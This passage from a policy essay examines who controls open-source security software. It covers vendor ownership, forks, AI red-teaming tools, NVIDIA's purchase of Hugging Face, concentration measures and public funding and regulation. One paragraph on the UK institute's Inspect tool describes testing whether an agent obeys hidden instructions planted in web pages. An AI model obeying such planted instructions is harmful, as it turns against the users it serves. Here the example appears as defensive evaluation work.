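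The evidence therefore supports the worry that donors shape which work gets done, but not the claim that they have bought decisions about particular pieces of code. Alpha-Omega could make both claims easier to check by publishing the terms of each grant and its reasons for turning down other applicants. Longer grants would also help, because a maintainer with three years of guaranteed pay can refuse a donor's request more easily than one whose contract comes up for renewal in six months.

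## When one vendor owns the project or the platform

A company that owns a project usually employs its maintainers, whereas donors have to persuade them. Aqua Security owns Trivy in this sense, and OpenAI owns Codex. Anyone may copy either project's code, but the owner keeps several kinds of power that the licence does not give away.

### What an owner keeps

A company that holds the copyright in a project can choose a different licence for the next version, but people who have earlier versions keep their rights to them. If hundreds of contributors each kept the copyright in their own part, the company might need permission from all of them to change the licence, which is why nobody can realistically relicense the Linux kernel. Many companies avoid this problem by asking contributors to sign an agreement that lets the company relicense their work. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache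 2.0 make this agreement less important, because they let anyone, including the owner, build the code into a closed product.

The owner also holds the trademark, so a rival version needs another name. It pays the people who know the code best and can move them to a closed product, leaving the open version legally free but neglected. It runs the site that hosts the code, the list of known bugs, and the inbox for reports of security flaws.

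The update channel can be even more powerful, because it reaches software that users have already installed. In April 2010, when the security company Sourcefire owned the open-source virus scanner ClamAV, ClamAV's developers sent out an update that deliberately stopped old versions from working. Users still had the right to run the old code, but the update disabled it. The developers did this because a bug in those versions would have made them fail on future updates, and they had announced the plan six months earlier. Some administrators still found out only when their mail servers stopped.

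Security software also depends on data feeds. A scanner checks a system against a list of known flaws, and a network monitor checks traffic against rules that describe known attacks. Someone has to add to these lists every day. An owner can therefore leave the program open and charge for the feed, and users who don't pay have a scanner that still runs but misses recently discovered flaws.

### What a fork needs

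The main check on these powers is that dissatisfied users can fork the project. The more easily a fork could succeed, the more this option protects them.

A community that wants to continue a project without its vendor needs a last version under an open licence, or it has to write the software again. It also needs developers who understand the software, money to pay them for years, and a new name that people come to trust. Enough users must be willing to move, because users report bugs, write extensions and attract sponsors.

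Forking a project is often more affordable than it seems. A fork that needs five engineers at $200,000 a year each costs $1 million a year, or $100,000 per company if ten companies share it. That is cheap for companies whose own products depend on the software. A thousand hospitals could do it for $1,000 each, but somebody would have to organise them, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. We should therefore expect companies that sell products built on open code, rather than ordinary users, to start most forks.

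### Four security projects and their rivals

In three of four precedents, the rival project began as a fork. In the fourth, Suricata's developers wrote new software to do the same job as Snort.

| Project | What the owner changed | Who responded | How users split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nessus | Closed the source of new versions in 2005 | Security consultants, then small German companies, with OpenVAS | Tenable, the owner, had about 44,000 customers for all its products in 2024, with no comparable count for OpenVAS |
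| Snort | Gave paying subscribers new rules first, from 2005 | A new foundation with US government money, with Suricata | Snort's site counts over 600,000 registered users, while Amazon's network firewall uses Suricata |
| Vault | Barred competing commercial uses of new versions in 2023 | Engineers from IBM and elsewhere, with OpenBao | Over 30,000 GitHub stars for Vault in 2025 and under 6,000 for OpenBao |
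| Semgrep | Restricted its rules and some features in December 2024 | More than ten security companies, with Opengrep | Over 10,000 GitHub stars for Semgrep in 2025 and roughly 2,000 for Opengrep |

The figures are weak evidence of market share. A GitHub star is a bookmark that people rarely remove, so star counts favour older projects. Registered users may have stopped using the software.

Nessus scans networks for known flaws. Renaud Deraison started it as an open-source project in 1998 and later co-founded Tenable. When Tenable closed the source, Deraison complained that almost no outsiders had helped improve the scanning engine, while competitors were selling products based on it. The complaint is fair, and the lack of outside contributors also explains why the fork started slowly. Anyone could use the last open version, but few outsiders knew the engine well.

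OpenVAS saw little activity in 2006 and 2007, according to its developers. It recovered after a company called Greenbone formed in 2008 to develop it, with support from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. The developers also had to build their own feed of tests, which became more important after Tenable limited its free feed to home users in 2008. Greenbone now runs OpenVAS and offers a free feed alongside a fuller one for paying customers. Users are therefore back with a scanner controlled by one company, though they can still fork it again.

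Snort, which watches network traffic for attacks, has kept its engine under an open licence through two corporate owners. Its author, Martin Roesch, founded the first, Sourcefire, which Cisco bought for $2.7 billion in 2013. The change in 2005 affected the rules Snort uses to detect attacks. Subscribers get new rules at once, but registered users now wait 30 days, which is a long time to go without protection from a new attack.

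Besides objecting to the delay, Suricata's founders wanted a monitor that could use several processor cores at once, which Snort did not do at the time, and a non-profit owner that no company could buy. The US Department of Homeland Security and the Navy helped pay for the project. The founders wrote Suricata from scratch, so they had no tested code to build on, but they made it read most rules in Snort's format so that users could reuse much of their work. The first stable version came out in 2010. Security Onion, a popular free package of monitoring tools, dropped Snort for Suricata in its second major version.

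The non-profit runs Suricata, but many users rely on rules from Emerging Threats, which the security company Proofpoint bought in 2015. Proofpoint still offers a free set of rules and sells a larger one. Competition from Suricata probably also helped people who stayed with Snort. Cisco had less reason to restrict Snort once a good alternative existed, and Snort 3, released in 2021, can use several processor cores.

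Vault stores passwords and encryption keys for other software. In August 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, moved new versions to the Business Source License, which lets people read and change the code but not offer it in a product that competes with HashiCorp's. Each version becomes open source after four years. Most users had no urgent reason to leave, partly because an organization that runs Vault for its own staff, such as a bank, lost almost nothing at first.

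OpenBao's developers started from the last open version of Vault, and one of Vault's former developers became a leading maintainer. They published their first stable release in July 2024, about 11 months after the licence change. HashiCorp had agreed to release security fixes under the old licence only until the end of 2023. In August 2025, the security company Cyata disclosed a group of flaws in Vault. Some of them also affected OpenBao, which had inherited the same code, and its developers had to write their own fixes. Developers who fork security software take on this work permanently, and it gets harder as the two versions diverge.

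IBM's involvement in OpenBao shows how quickly a sponsor's interests can change. Its engineers helped start the project, a rival to HashiCorp's Vault, and IBM then bought HashiCorp for $6.4 billion in a deal that closed in February 2025. OpenBao continued with other contributors, including GitLab, which chose it as the basis for its own secrets manager. The project joined OpenSSF in June 2025. IBM has a seat on the board that controls OpenSSF's budget, so it has some influence over the money available to OpenBao, but none over its code.

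Semgrep searches source code for patterns that suggest a security flaw. Its engine stayed open, but the company put its ready-made rules under a licence that forbids using them in competing products or selling them as a service. The company also made users log in to see some details of a scan's results, such as the fingerprint other software uses to recognise the same finding in two scans. The fingerprint matters much more to companies that build products on the scanner than to someone who runs one scan.

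More than ten such companies, including Aikido, Endor Labs and Orca Security, announced Opengrep in January 2025, about six weeks after the change. They had the open engine, a shared budget and existing customers, whom they could move to Opengrep by changing the scanner inside their products. They also hired specialists in OCaml, the uncommon programming language in which the engine is written. Opengrep therefore met the conditions much sooner than OpenVAS had. But Semgrep's objection to competitors selling its work had some merit, and the companies behind the fork were defending their own business as well as the public's access.

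A last open version made three of these rivals possible, but steady funding had more effect on how quickly they became useful. None of them drove the original out of the market. The forks protected users who were prepared to move, and gave others somewhere to go if the owner's terms got worse.

### Who owns the AI security tools

The same test gives mixed results for five widely used AI security tools. All five have permissive licences, which let anyone fork the current version but also let the owners release future versions under closed terms.

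| Tool | What it does | Owner in 2026 | What a fork would find hardest to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Attacks models to find weaknesses | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's researchers |
| PyRIT | Automates attacks on AI systems | Microsoft | Microsoft's AI red team |
| Promptfoo | Tests prompts, models and agents | OpenAI, which announced the purchase in March | The server that writes many of its attacks |
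| Safetensors | Stores model weights safely | The PyTorch Foundation | Agreement on any change to the format |
| Inspect | Runs safety evaluations of models | The UK's AI Security Institute | Government staff and funding |

Leon Derczynski started garak as an academic and brought it to NVIDIA, which now employs its main developers. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, built PyRIT. Both companies sell or release models that customers might test with these tools, and NVIDIA also makes Model Risk Bench. This doesn't make the tools biased, and users can check which attacks they run because the code is open. However, it is harder to notice an attack that the owner decided not to add.

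The feed problem is worse for these tools than for Nessus. A test for a ten-year-old flaw in a web server is useful because some people still run the old server. But AI developers train new models to resist known jailbreaks, so an old collection of attacks soon makes new models look safe. Anyone who forks garak needs people to keep inventing attacks as well as maintain the code.

Promptfoo's users already depend on such a feed. By default, Promptfoo's own server writes many of the attacks the tool uses. Users can turn this off and have another model write them, but some kinds of test then stop working. When OpenAI bought Promptfoo, it promised to keep the project open source, but that promise covers the code users install more clearly than it covers the server. A company that uses Promptfoo to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic would be wise to also run a second tool.

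Switching scanners is easy because they store very little, whereas moving a company's passwords out of Vault is risky. A tester can run garak and PyRIT on the same model in one afternoon and compare the results. As long as NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and a British public body each maintain a tool, none of them can do much harm by neglecting its own.

Safetensors is different, because its value comes from everyone using the same format. A file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header, which lists what is in the file, and then the numbers. A good programmer could write a new reader in a day, but changing the format would mean persuading the makers of thousands of programs. Hugging Face moved the project to the PyTorch Foundation in April, so nobody can get the Safetensors name by buying Hugging Face. But Hugging Face still employs the project's leading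 maintainers, who would become NVIDIA's employees if NVIDIA bought the company.

### Why NVIDIA is buying Hugging Face

On 3 September, the day after the Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, NVIDIA confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. According to KSL, about $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's investors, and up to $1 billion in shares would be used to retain its employees. The purchase price is roughly a thousand times the $12.5 million that seven AI and technology companies granted to open-source security in March.

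Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached NVIDIA. In CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), a television interview transcript, he said that open-source AI had reached a turning point and needed more resources, scale and visibility. He saw two possible futures, one in which most people rent AI from a few closed developers and another in which they own and build it themselves. The July break-in had strengthened his view because closed models had failed his investigators. He wanted to grow Hugging Face from 18 million users to 100 million and keep running it as a "neutral platform" inside NVIDIA.

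Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told CNBC that he would have preferred Hugging Face to stay independent, but that there were other bidders and he wanted it to end up in a good home. He also gave commercial reasons, saying that about half of NVIDIA's business comes from customers other than the big cloud providers and that open models largely drive that half. Huang argued that NVIDIA has no need to force anyone onto its chips because it benefits whenever AI advances.

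Delangue had previously been more wary of large owners. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls that he saw "concentration of power" as "the biggest risk in AI" and turned down $500 million from NVIDIA last year. The Financial Times had reported that the founders wanted to protect the platform's independence, because the investment would have made NVIDIA its largest minority shareholder. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, Delangue did not confirm the offer when reporters asked, and said that reports about the company's fundraising could be far from reality.

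The price suggests that NVIDIA expects most of the benefit to come from outside Hugging Face's own sales. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that it is about 86 times the platform's annualised revenue of $150 million. NVIDIA's revenue was over $200 billion in its last full financial year. If owning Hugging Face raised that by 1 per cent, NVIDIA would gain more than $2 billion a year, over 13 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue.

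NVIDIA could make such a gain without mistreating anyone, since more open models mean more demand for its chips. I don't expect it to close the platform, because that would drive away the users it is paying for. But based on the same figures, even a slight preference for NVIDIA's hardware could be worth more to it than all of Hugging Face's subscriptions.

### The promises

NVIDIA has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, that developers will choose their own models, software frameworks, cloud services and chips, and that nobody will need NVIDIA hardware to build on the platform or deploy a model through it. In a filing with the US financial regulator, it added that users will still be able to upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and that the platform will support other chipmakers, according to Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face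 and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026). A company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors in such a filing, but that protection is meant for investors, and a developer whose model drops in the search results would have trouble using it.

These promises are useful, and outsiders can check some of them. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* suggests checking whether Hugging Face's software still lets users download from another site, whether the interface that programs use to reach the platform stays the same, and whether model pages can still include instructions for running a model on any company's chips.

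The announcement includes no commitment on search or ranking. The site has 3 million models, and most people see only the few it shows first. Hugging Face lists "trending" models first unless the user chooses another order, and it decides how to calculate the trend. NVIDIA has published more than 500 models there and would own the list that ranks them, so it could move them up a few places without breaking any of its promises.

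It also doesn't specifically address routing. Many users send requests through Hugging Face instead of downloading a model, and Hugging Face passes each request to a company that runs the model. Some of those companies use chips that compete with NVIDIA's. Cerebras, for example, makes its own. Even if NVIDIA's hardware is "not required", it can still be the default. If nine in ten users keep a default, whoever sets it directs most of the traffic, even though every user is free to change it.

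A third gap concerns Transformers, the open-source library that many programs use to load models. When a developer invents a new kind of model, people can't easily use it until Transformers supports it. Eric Hartford, who created the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini that this makes Hugging Face the "gatekeeper for model releases". He thinks Hugging Face has favoured NVIDIA only because most users have NVIDIA chips, but he expects ownership to change its incentives. If the maintainers took two days to review NVIDIA's changes and three weeks to review AMD's, AMD's customers would get each new model later. The Indian Express (2026) reports a similar worry, that models on the site could run fastest on NVIDIA's hardware.

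NVIDIA would also gain information. Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra said in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) that NVIDIA would see which models and datasets were gaining popularity weeks before the technology press did, and could design chips accordingly. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face in 2023, so they will get part of the purchase price. But they will lose their stakes in the platform, and NVIDIA will be able to see how developers use the three companies' chips on it.

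NVIDIA could close most of these gaps with little effort. It could publish the ranking formula, choose the default host by price and measured speed, and report how long each chipmaker waits for a review. It could also give its promises an end date at least, say, ten years away, since they currently have none.

Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, where most open-source developers keep their code, gives some idea of how long vendors keep such promises. Microsoft paid $7.5 billion in 2018 and said that GitHub would operate independently and remain an open platform. Many developers threatened to leave, but GitHub grew from 28 million users to more than 180 million by 2025, and it stayed open to Microsoft's competitors. It became less independent in August 2025, when its chief executive announced his departure and Microsoft moved the company into its AI division without replacing him.

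NVIDIA's promises already faced one such test when Huang, who made them, resigned on 12 November after reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Pragya (2026), in *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, reported doubts about whether a new leader would continue his strategy. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Business Standard's *After 11 days as interim CEO*. Nothing changed at Hugging Face, but for 11 days its users had to wonder how much NVIDIA's commitment depended on Huang.

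### What regulators are asking

NVIDIA expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree. Reuters reported in late October that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how NVIDIA might use the platform to harm rivals (published by NDTV as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Officials have also asked who Hugging Face's competitors are. The report relies on two unnamed people, and the inquiries may not lead to any action.

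The department was already investigating NVIDIA's wider conduct, and as part of that investigation it has looked at NVIDIA's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD. SchedMD's open-source software schedules work on many of the world's supercomputers. Some AI specialists worried about their access to the software, and NVIDIA promised to keep it open. People can study this case before the Hugging Face deal closes to see how NVIDIA treats a neutral tool after buying it.

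NVIDIA argues to regulators that the purchase will spread power out. Justin Boitano, a vice-president, said that closed developers increasingly dominate AI and that an open platform works against this. The argument is reasonable for models but doesn't address the department's question, which is mostly about chips, where NVIDIA itself is dominant.

Regulators have stopped an NVIDIA acquisition before. In 2020 it agreed to buy Arm, which licenses chip designs to hundreds of companies, for $40 billion. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal in December 2021, and NVIDIA abandoned it in February 2022. noze cautions that the cases differ, because NVIDIA's competitors needed Arm's designs to make their chips, whereas they use Hugging Face to reach customers. Regulators may therefore prefer to approve the Hugging Face deal with conditions about equal access.

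### Why a hub is harder to fork than code

If NVIDIA broke its promises, users would have trouble forking Hugging Face as OpenBao's developers forked Vault. The most important condition for a fork is a last open-source version to start from, and Hugging Face publishes its libraries as open source but not the software that runs the site. Rivals would have to write their own site, as Suricata's developers wrote their own monitor.

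They could copy many of the models and afford to store them. If the average model took up 10 gigabytes, 3 million models would need 30 million gigabytes, which would cost $600,000 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte, a common price for cloud storage. Downloads would add $1.8 million a month if each of 18 million users fetched one such model a month at 1 cent per gigabyte. A group of large companies could easily afford this, but a volunteer project could not.

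But they couldn't copy everything. Only the owners could move companies' private models on Hugging Face and the models that some developers release only to people who accept their terms. Copying the weights alone also leaves out a lot. noze points out that the instructions for running a model are in a separate file, and that other people often publish the compressed versions that fit on ordinary machines. Hugging Face's own investigators used a version of GLM-5.2 that NVIDIA had published, according to Artificial Studio.

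Hugging Face's download library also contains the site's address as its default, so any program that uses the library to request a model by name connects to that site. A user can change the address in a few seconds with one setting, HF_ENDPOINT, but millions of scripts, tutorials and company systems rely on the default, and most of their authors will never hear of the setting.

The largest obstacle is that people use Hugging Face because other people do. Developers publish where they expect to find users, and users search where they expect to find models. If a rival hub persuaded a tenth of developers to publish only there, a user who moved would gain their models but lose everyone else's. Almost all users would stay, and the developers would soon return. OpenBao, a fork of Vault, doesn't have this problem, because a bank that runs it gets the full benefit even if no other bank does.

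Developers can weaken this effect by publishing in two places at once, which takes little extra work. Alibaba's ModelScope already hosts many of the same models for users in China, where the authorities block Hugging Face. A second hub can therefore survive if users have a strong enough reason to be there, although in this case the reason was the government's block, and ModelScope also has a single owner.

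An organisation that depends on a few models doesn't need a second hub. It can keep its own copies, record exactly which version it uses and check each file against a published fingerprint, as noze recommends. This protects the models it already has, but it doesn't help the organisation find new models or help new developers find an audience.

### Measuring one vendor's share

Competition regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and anyone can apply it to an open-source project. The calculation squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results:

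HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Squaring makes large shares count for more. The index is 10,000 if one company writes all the changes and approaches zero if thousands of contributors each write a few. If five companies write 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of a project's changes, the index is 2,500 + 400 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 3,200. Five companies with equal shares would score 5 × 400 = 2,000.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. For the first project, that is 10,000 / 3,200, or about 3.1, so although it has five contributors, it is about as concentrated as a project with three equal ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so both examples would qualify. That threshold is too strict for software projects, since many good ones have only two or three serious contributors.

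The index also rises when one company buys another. If their shares are *a* and *b*, it rises by 2*ab*, so a takeover between two of the five equal companies adds 2 × 20 × 20 = 800, bringing it to 2,800. The project then has four independent contributors instead of five, even though the code contributions haven't changed. Anyone who calculates the index has to track who owns whom, or they will count GitHub and Microsoft separately.

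How concentrated control of a project appears depends on what people count. A company can raise its share of changes by splitting its work into small pieces or by letting an AI model write thousands of lines. Counting reviews, or the people who can publish a release, often shows better who is in charge. If five companies each wrote 20 per cent of a project's code but one of them holds the only release key, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared percentage shares) is 2,000 for code and 10,000 for releases.

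No version of the index covers the trademark, the update channel or the feed. The index is also a poor guide when a company buys a business in a different market, as NVIDIA is doing with Hugging Face. NVIDIA describes itself as the largest contributor to Hugging Face, but its 500 models are about 0.02 per cent of the 3 million there, which adds practically nothing to an index of uploads. The purchase would make NVIDIA the site's owner without changing that share.

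## What public money, law and institutions add

NVIDIA needs approval from regulators to buy Hugging Face, but not from the site's 18 million users. Foundations also give users little say. OpenSSF, for example, reserves most of its board votes for paying companies. Outsiders can still gain power. A non-profit can run a service that everyone needs, a government can pay people to take part, a law can impose duties, and a public agency can write guidance or build tools itself.

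### A free service run by a non-profit

Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular key belongs to a particular domain. Without it, an eavesdropper could offer visitors a different key and read everything they send. Browsers accept certificates only from authorities their makers trust. Before 2015, most of those authorities charged for certificates and left site owners to install and renew them by hand, so many small sites went without.

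Let's Encrypt automated the work. Suppose a clinic wants a certificate for its website:

1. A program on the clinic's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate for the clinic's domain name.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code and asks the program to publish it at a set address on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt looks for the code from several places on the internet, so that an attacker who has hijacked one network route can't easily fool it.
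4. If the code is there, whoever runs the program must control the site. Let's Encrypt signs the certificate, and the program installs it.
5. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires, traditionally after 90 days.

The protocol for this exchange, ACME, became an IETF standard in 2019. Any authority can offer the same service, and any programmer can write software that uses it.

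Firefox loaded about 40 per cent of pages over encrypted connections in late 2015 and about 80 per cent by 2020. Let's Encrypt contributed to this rise, but so did Google, which started to favour encrypted sites in its search results in 2014 and began to label unencrypted pages "not secure" in its browser in 2018. Google's pressure would have been hard on small sites if certificates had still required money and effort. By early 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued certificates for more than 220 million domain names. It planned to spend about $3.6 million that year, or about 2.4 cents for each of the roughly 150 million websites it was serving.

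The Internet Security Research Group, a Californian non-profit, runs Let's Encrypt with money from companies, foundations and individual donors. Its board has included people from Cisco, Mozilla and Amazon, as well as from the University of Michigan and two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union. Website owners don't elect the board, so they have no more formal say than the users of an OpenSSF project. But they gained free encryption and, because ACME is an open standard, the ability to switch providers. Google and others now issue free certificates through ACME too, and switching to one of them can be as simple as changing an address in the settings.

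Its success also made the web dependent on Let's Encrypt. In February 2020 its staff found a bug in how its software checked which authorities a domain's owner allows to issue certificates. When a request covered several domain names, the software sometimes checked one name several times instead of each name once. The bug affected about three million valid certificates, and industry rules required Let's Encrypt to cancel them within five days. It cancelled about 1.7 million and left more than a million in place, because cancelling those would have broken sites that had not yet replaced their certificates. This was probably safer for the public, but a smaller authority might have found it much harder to keep browsers' trust after missing such a deadline.

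Browser makers also retain power over Let's Encrypt, since a certificate that browsers reject is useless. In 2025, in a vote not open to website owners, browser makers and certificate authorities decided to cut the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029.

A non-profit could run some AI security services in the same way, though few would be as cheap. Publishing signed fingerprints of models, so that users could check their downloads, would cost little. On the rough assumptions used earlier, storing a full copy of Hugging Face's public models and serving downloads would cost about $2.4 million a month, or $28.8 million a year. That figure excludes staff and is eight times what Let's Encrypt planned to spend in 2019.

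### Germany's money for maintainers

Governments can pay for open-source work without running it. Germany started the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, and it is now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, which belongs to the federal innovation office SPRIND. *The Sovereign Tech Fund*, by Groh and Krakenbürger, reports that the fund invested more than €23.5 million in over 60 technologies in its first two years, or roughly €390,000 each. The fund looks for widely used software that gets too little support, commissions agreed work and requires the results to carry an open licence.

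Public money strengthens the power to change software because it pays people who know the code to improve it. But commissioned work can leave routine tasks undone, as OpenSSL's commercial contracts did. GNOME received €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2023 for work that included accessibility and security, yet in August 2026 one person was enforcing its deadlines for fixing flaws. The Sovereign Tech Agency, which runs the fund, has tried to fill this gap by supporting maintainers directly. *Sovereign Tech Fellowship* introduces the first six maintainers, who took part in a one-year pilot.

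A second pilot, in Germany, deals more directly with who sets standards: it aims to bring open-source maintainers into standards bodies. Three-quarters of the maintainers who lead open-source infrastructure projects rely on technical standards, but they rarely get to help develop them, according to Biometric Update's *Germany launches program to bring open source maintainers into standards bodies*. To take part, volunteers have to give up paid working time and pay for travel.

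The agency therefore offered to pay up to ten maintainers for about ten hours of standards work a week from June 2026 to June 2027. It's FOSS's *Sovereign Tech Agency Opens Paid Standards Program for Open Source Maintainers* reports a stipend of €4,800 to €5,200 a month, or roughly €110 to €120 an hour, and the agency also pays participation fees and travel. It prefers to contract with maintainers directly instead of through an institution, which should make it easier for them to disagree with an employer.

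Ten stipends, which cost about €600,000 a year, put ten people with practical experience into the groups where experts write the standards. None of the other instruments strengthens the power to decide so directly. But the scheme is tiny, and Sovereign Tech Agency's *Sovereign Tech Standards* names only the IETF, ISO and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) as the pilot's targets. That leaves out JTC 21, the committee behind Europe's AI standards. A year is also short for standards work, and a maintainer whose stipend ends before the committee votes may have to leave the final text to salaried participants.

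The main objection to public funding is that taxpayers end up maintaining software that companies profit from. Open Source Initiative's *Investing in Open Source sustainability* endorses a plan by the think tank OpenForum Europe for an EU fund modelled on Germany's. The plan asks for at least €350 million over seven years, and Microsoft's GitHub commissioned the study behind it. Companies would save money if governments paid for this work, but the public depends on the same code, and maintainers with several kinds of funder can more easily refuse any one of them. An EU fund would also make maintainers less dependent on the German budget. Users of the CVE programme know the risk of depending on one government, because the programme relies on a single US contract.

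### Duties for open-source stewards

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act creates a legal role for organisations that look after open-source software. An open-source software steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it viable. What someone owes under the Act depends on their relationship to the software:

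| Who | Position under the Act | Largest fines for serious breaches |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer who publishes free software, or anyone who only contributes code | Outside the Act for that software | None |
| A foundation or company that sustains free software for commercial use | Steward, with light duties | None |
| A company that charges for the software or uses it to make money from other services | Manufacturer, with full duties | €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

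A steward must write a security policy that covers how developers handle flaws and share information about them. If a national market surveillance authority asks, the steward must hand over the policy and cooperate in reducing risks. To the extent that it is involved in developing the software, the steward must also report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. It must also report serious incidents that affect the systems it provides for the software's development.

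The same company can be both a steward and a manufacturer. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission's guidance of July 2026 treats a company that offers free and paid versions of a product as the steward of the free one. Aqua Security would therefore probably be the steward of the free Trivy and the manufacturer of its commercial scanner. OpenAI charges nothing for Codex's code, but might still count as a manufacturer because Codex brings customers to its paid models. The guidance isn't legally binding, so courts could disagree.

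The EU's Cyber Resilience Act entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The wording suggests that the reporting duty for open-source stewards also starts on the later date, because only the article on stewards extends the duty to them, and that article isn't among those that apply early. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA*, a law firm's edition of the text, also dates the article to December 2027, though some compliance guides treat stewards' reporting duty as having started in September 2026.

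The Act strengthens the power to inspect, but mostly through authorities, which can demand a steward's policy while members of the public can only ask for it. It also provides for voluntary security attestations, which users and public administrations could start or pay for themselves. The Act should also strengthen the power to change software, because manufacturers that fix a flaw in an open-source component will have to share the fix with its maintainers. Maintainers with a backlog need fixes more than additional reports. Manufacturers will also normally have to support commercial products for at least five years, which gives customers time to leave.

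The light regime for stewards is sensible because a foundation facing large fines might stop hosting risky but important projects. The main objection is that an authority can't fine a steward who does nothing. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* notes that not every project needs a steward, and a project run by one volunteer, as xz was, may have none. The Act then relies on manufacturers to check the components they use. Manufacturers should bear the cost because they profit from the software, but the rule helps only if they actually examine the components instead of just completing the paperwork.

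### What developers feared and won

The first draft, from September 2022, would have treated many more open-source developers as manufacturers. It exempted free software only outside "commercial activity", and defined that term broadly enough to worry projects that charged for support. A foundation might have had to certify code it gave away and pay a large fine if it made a mistake.

In April 2023, Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023) complained that open-source developers had been underrepresented in the drafting, although their code made up more than 70 per cent of the software in digital products in Europe. That September, the Eclipse Foundation (2023) signed another letter warning that the law could increase large corporations' control over open-source projects. The fear was plausible, because large companies can afford compliance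 staff that small projects can't.

The Open Source Initiative asked lawmakers to exclude from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) everything that happens before software is deployed commercially, and to make only those who profit directly responsible for the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. According to the Initiative's *We offered to help with the CRA and the regulators listened!*, lawmakers accepted this. The final text doesn't treat free software as commercial merely because companies fund it or contribute to it, and it allows donations without a profit motive.

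As first published, the exemption from fines did not cover the paragraph that sets the largest fines, including those for breaching the reporting rules. In principle, a steward who failed to report an exploited flaw could have been fined €15 million. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) extended the exemption to that paragraph by correcting one number.

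Developers therefore had more influence over this law than they have over many projects' boards. But the people who won the changes mostly came from established foundations with enough staff to follow a law for more than a year. They continue to influence the technical standards. Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA* describes the organisation as a key partner of ETSI, a European standards body that put 17 draft standards for the Act out for public enquiry in August 2026. A patient whose hospital runs the software could in theory also comment, but only if they knew about the drafts.

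### Agencies that consult and build tools

NIST launched its AI consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, universities and civil society groups. Members sign a research agreement and contribute expertise, data or tools to shared work on testing AI. They advise NIST, which decides what to publish. Google gets no extra votes for its size, but it can send more people than a charity can.

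Anyone, including people outside the consortium, could answer NIST's 2026 request for information on agent security without paying a membership fee or needing a vote by existing members. Commenting gives outsiders less power than a share in the decision would, because NIST can ignore a good comment. Companies can also ignore NIST's guidelines, which are voluntary. Even so, a patients' group would find it much easier to answer NIST's request than to take part in the Agentic AI Foundation's committee.

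NIST's agenda can also change with the government. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that a new version of the consortium's agreement dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Elected governments are entitled to set priorities for public agencies, but members who had joined to work on one set of problems now had to accept another or leave.

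Britain's AI Security Institute provides Inspect, testing software that outsiders can keep. A tester specifies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them, and a method of scoring the results. For example, to find out whether an agent obeys hidden instructions, a tester could plant some in 100 web pages, have the agent summarise each page in a sandbox, and count how often it follows them. The same test can run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Z.ai, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on each developer's own figures.

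Inspect strengthens the powers to examine and test models. Independent research groups such as METR and Epoch AI use it, and other researchers contribute tests to a shared collection. Because Inspect has an open licence, they could carry on with it if the institute lost its funding. But the software can't make a company grant access to an unreleased model, and the institute doesn't publish all of its most sensitive tests. Its priorities have also shifted. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

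### Who writes the Accord's minimum standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to control what its models can do, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check those controls, and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

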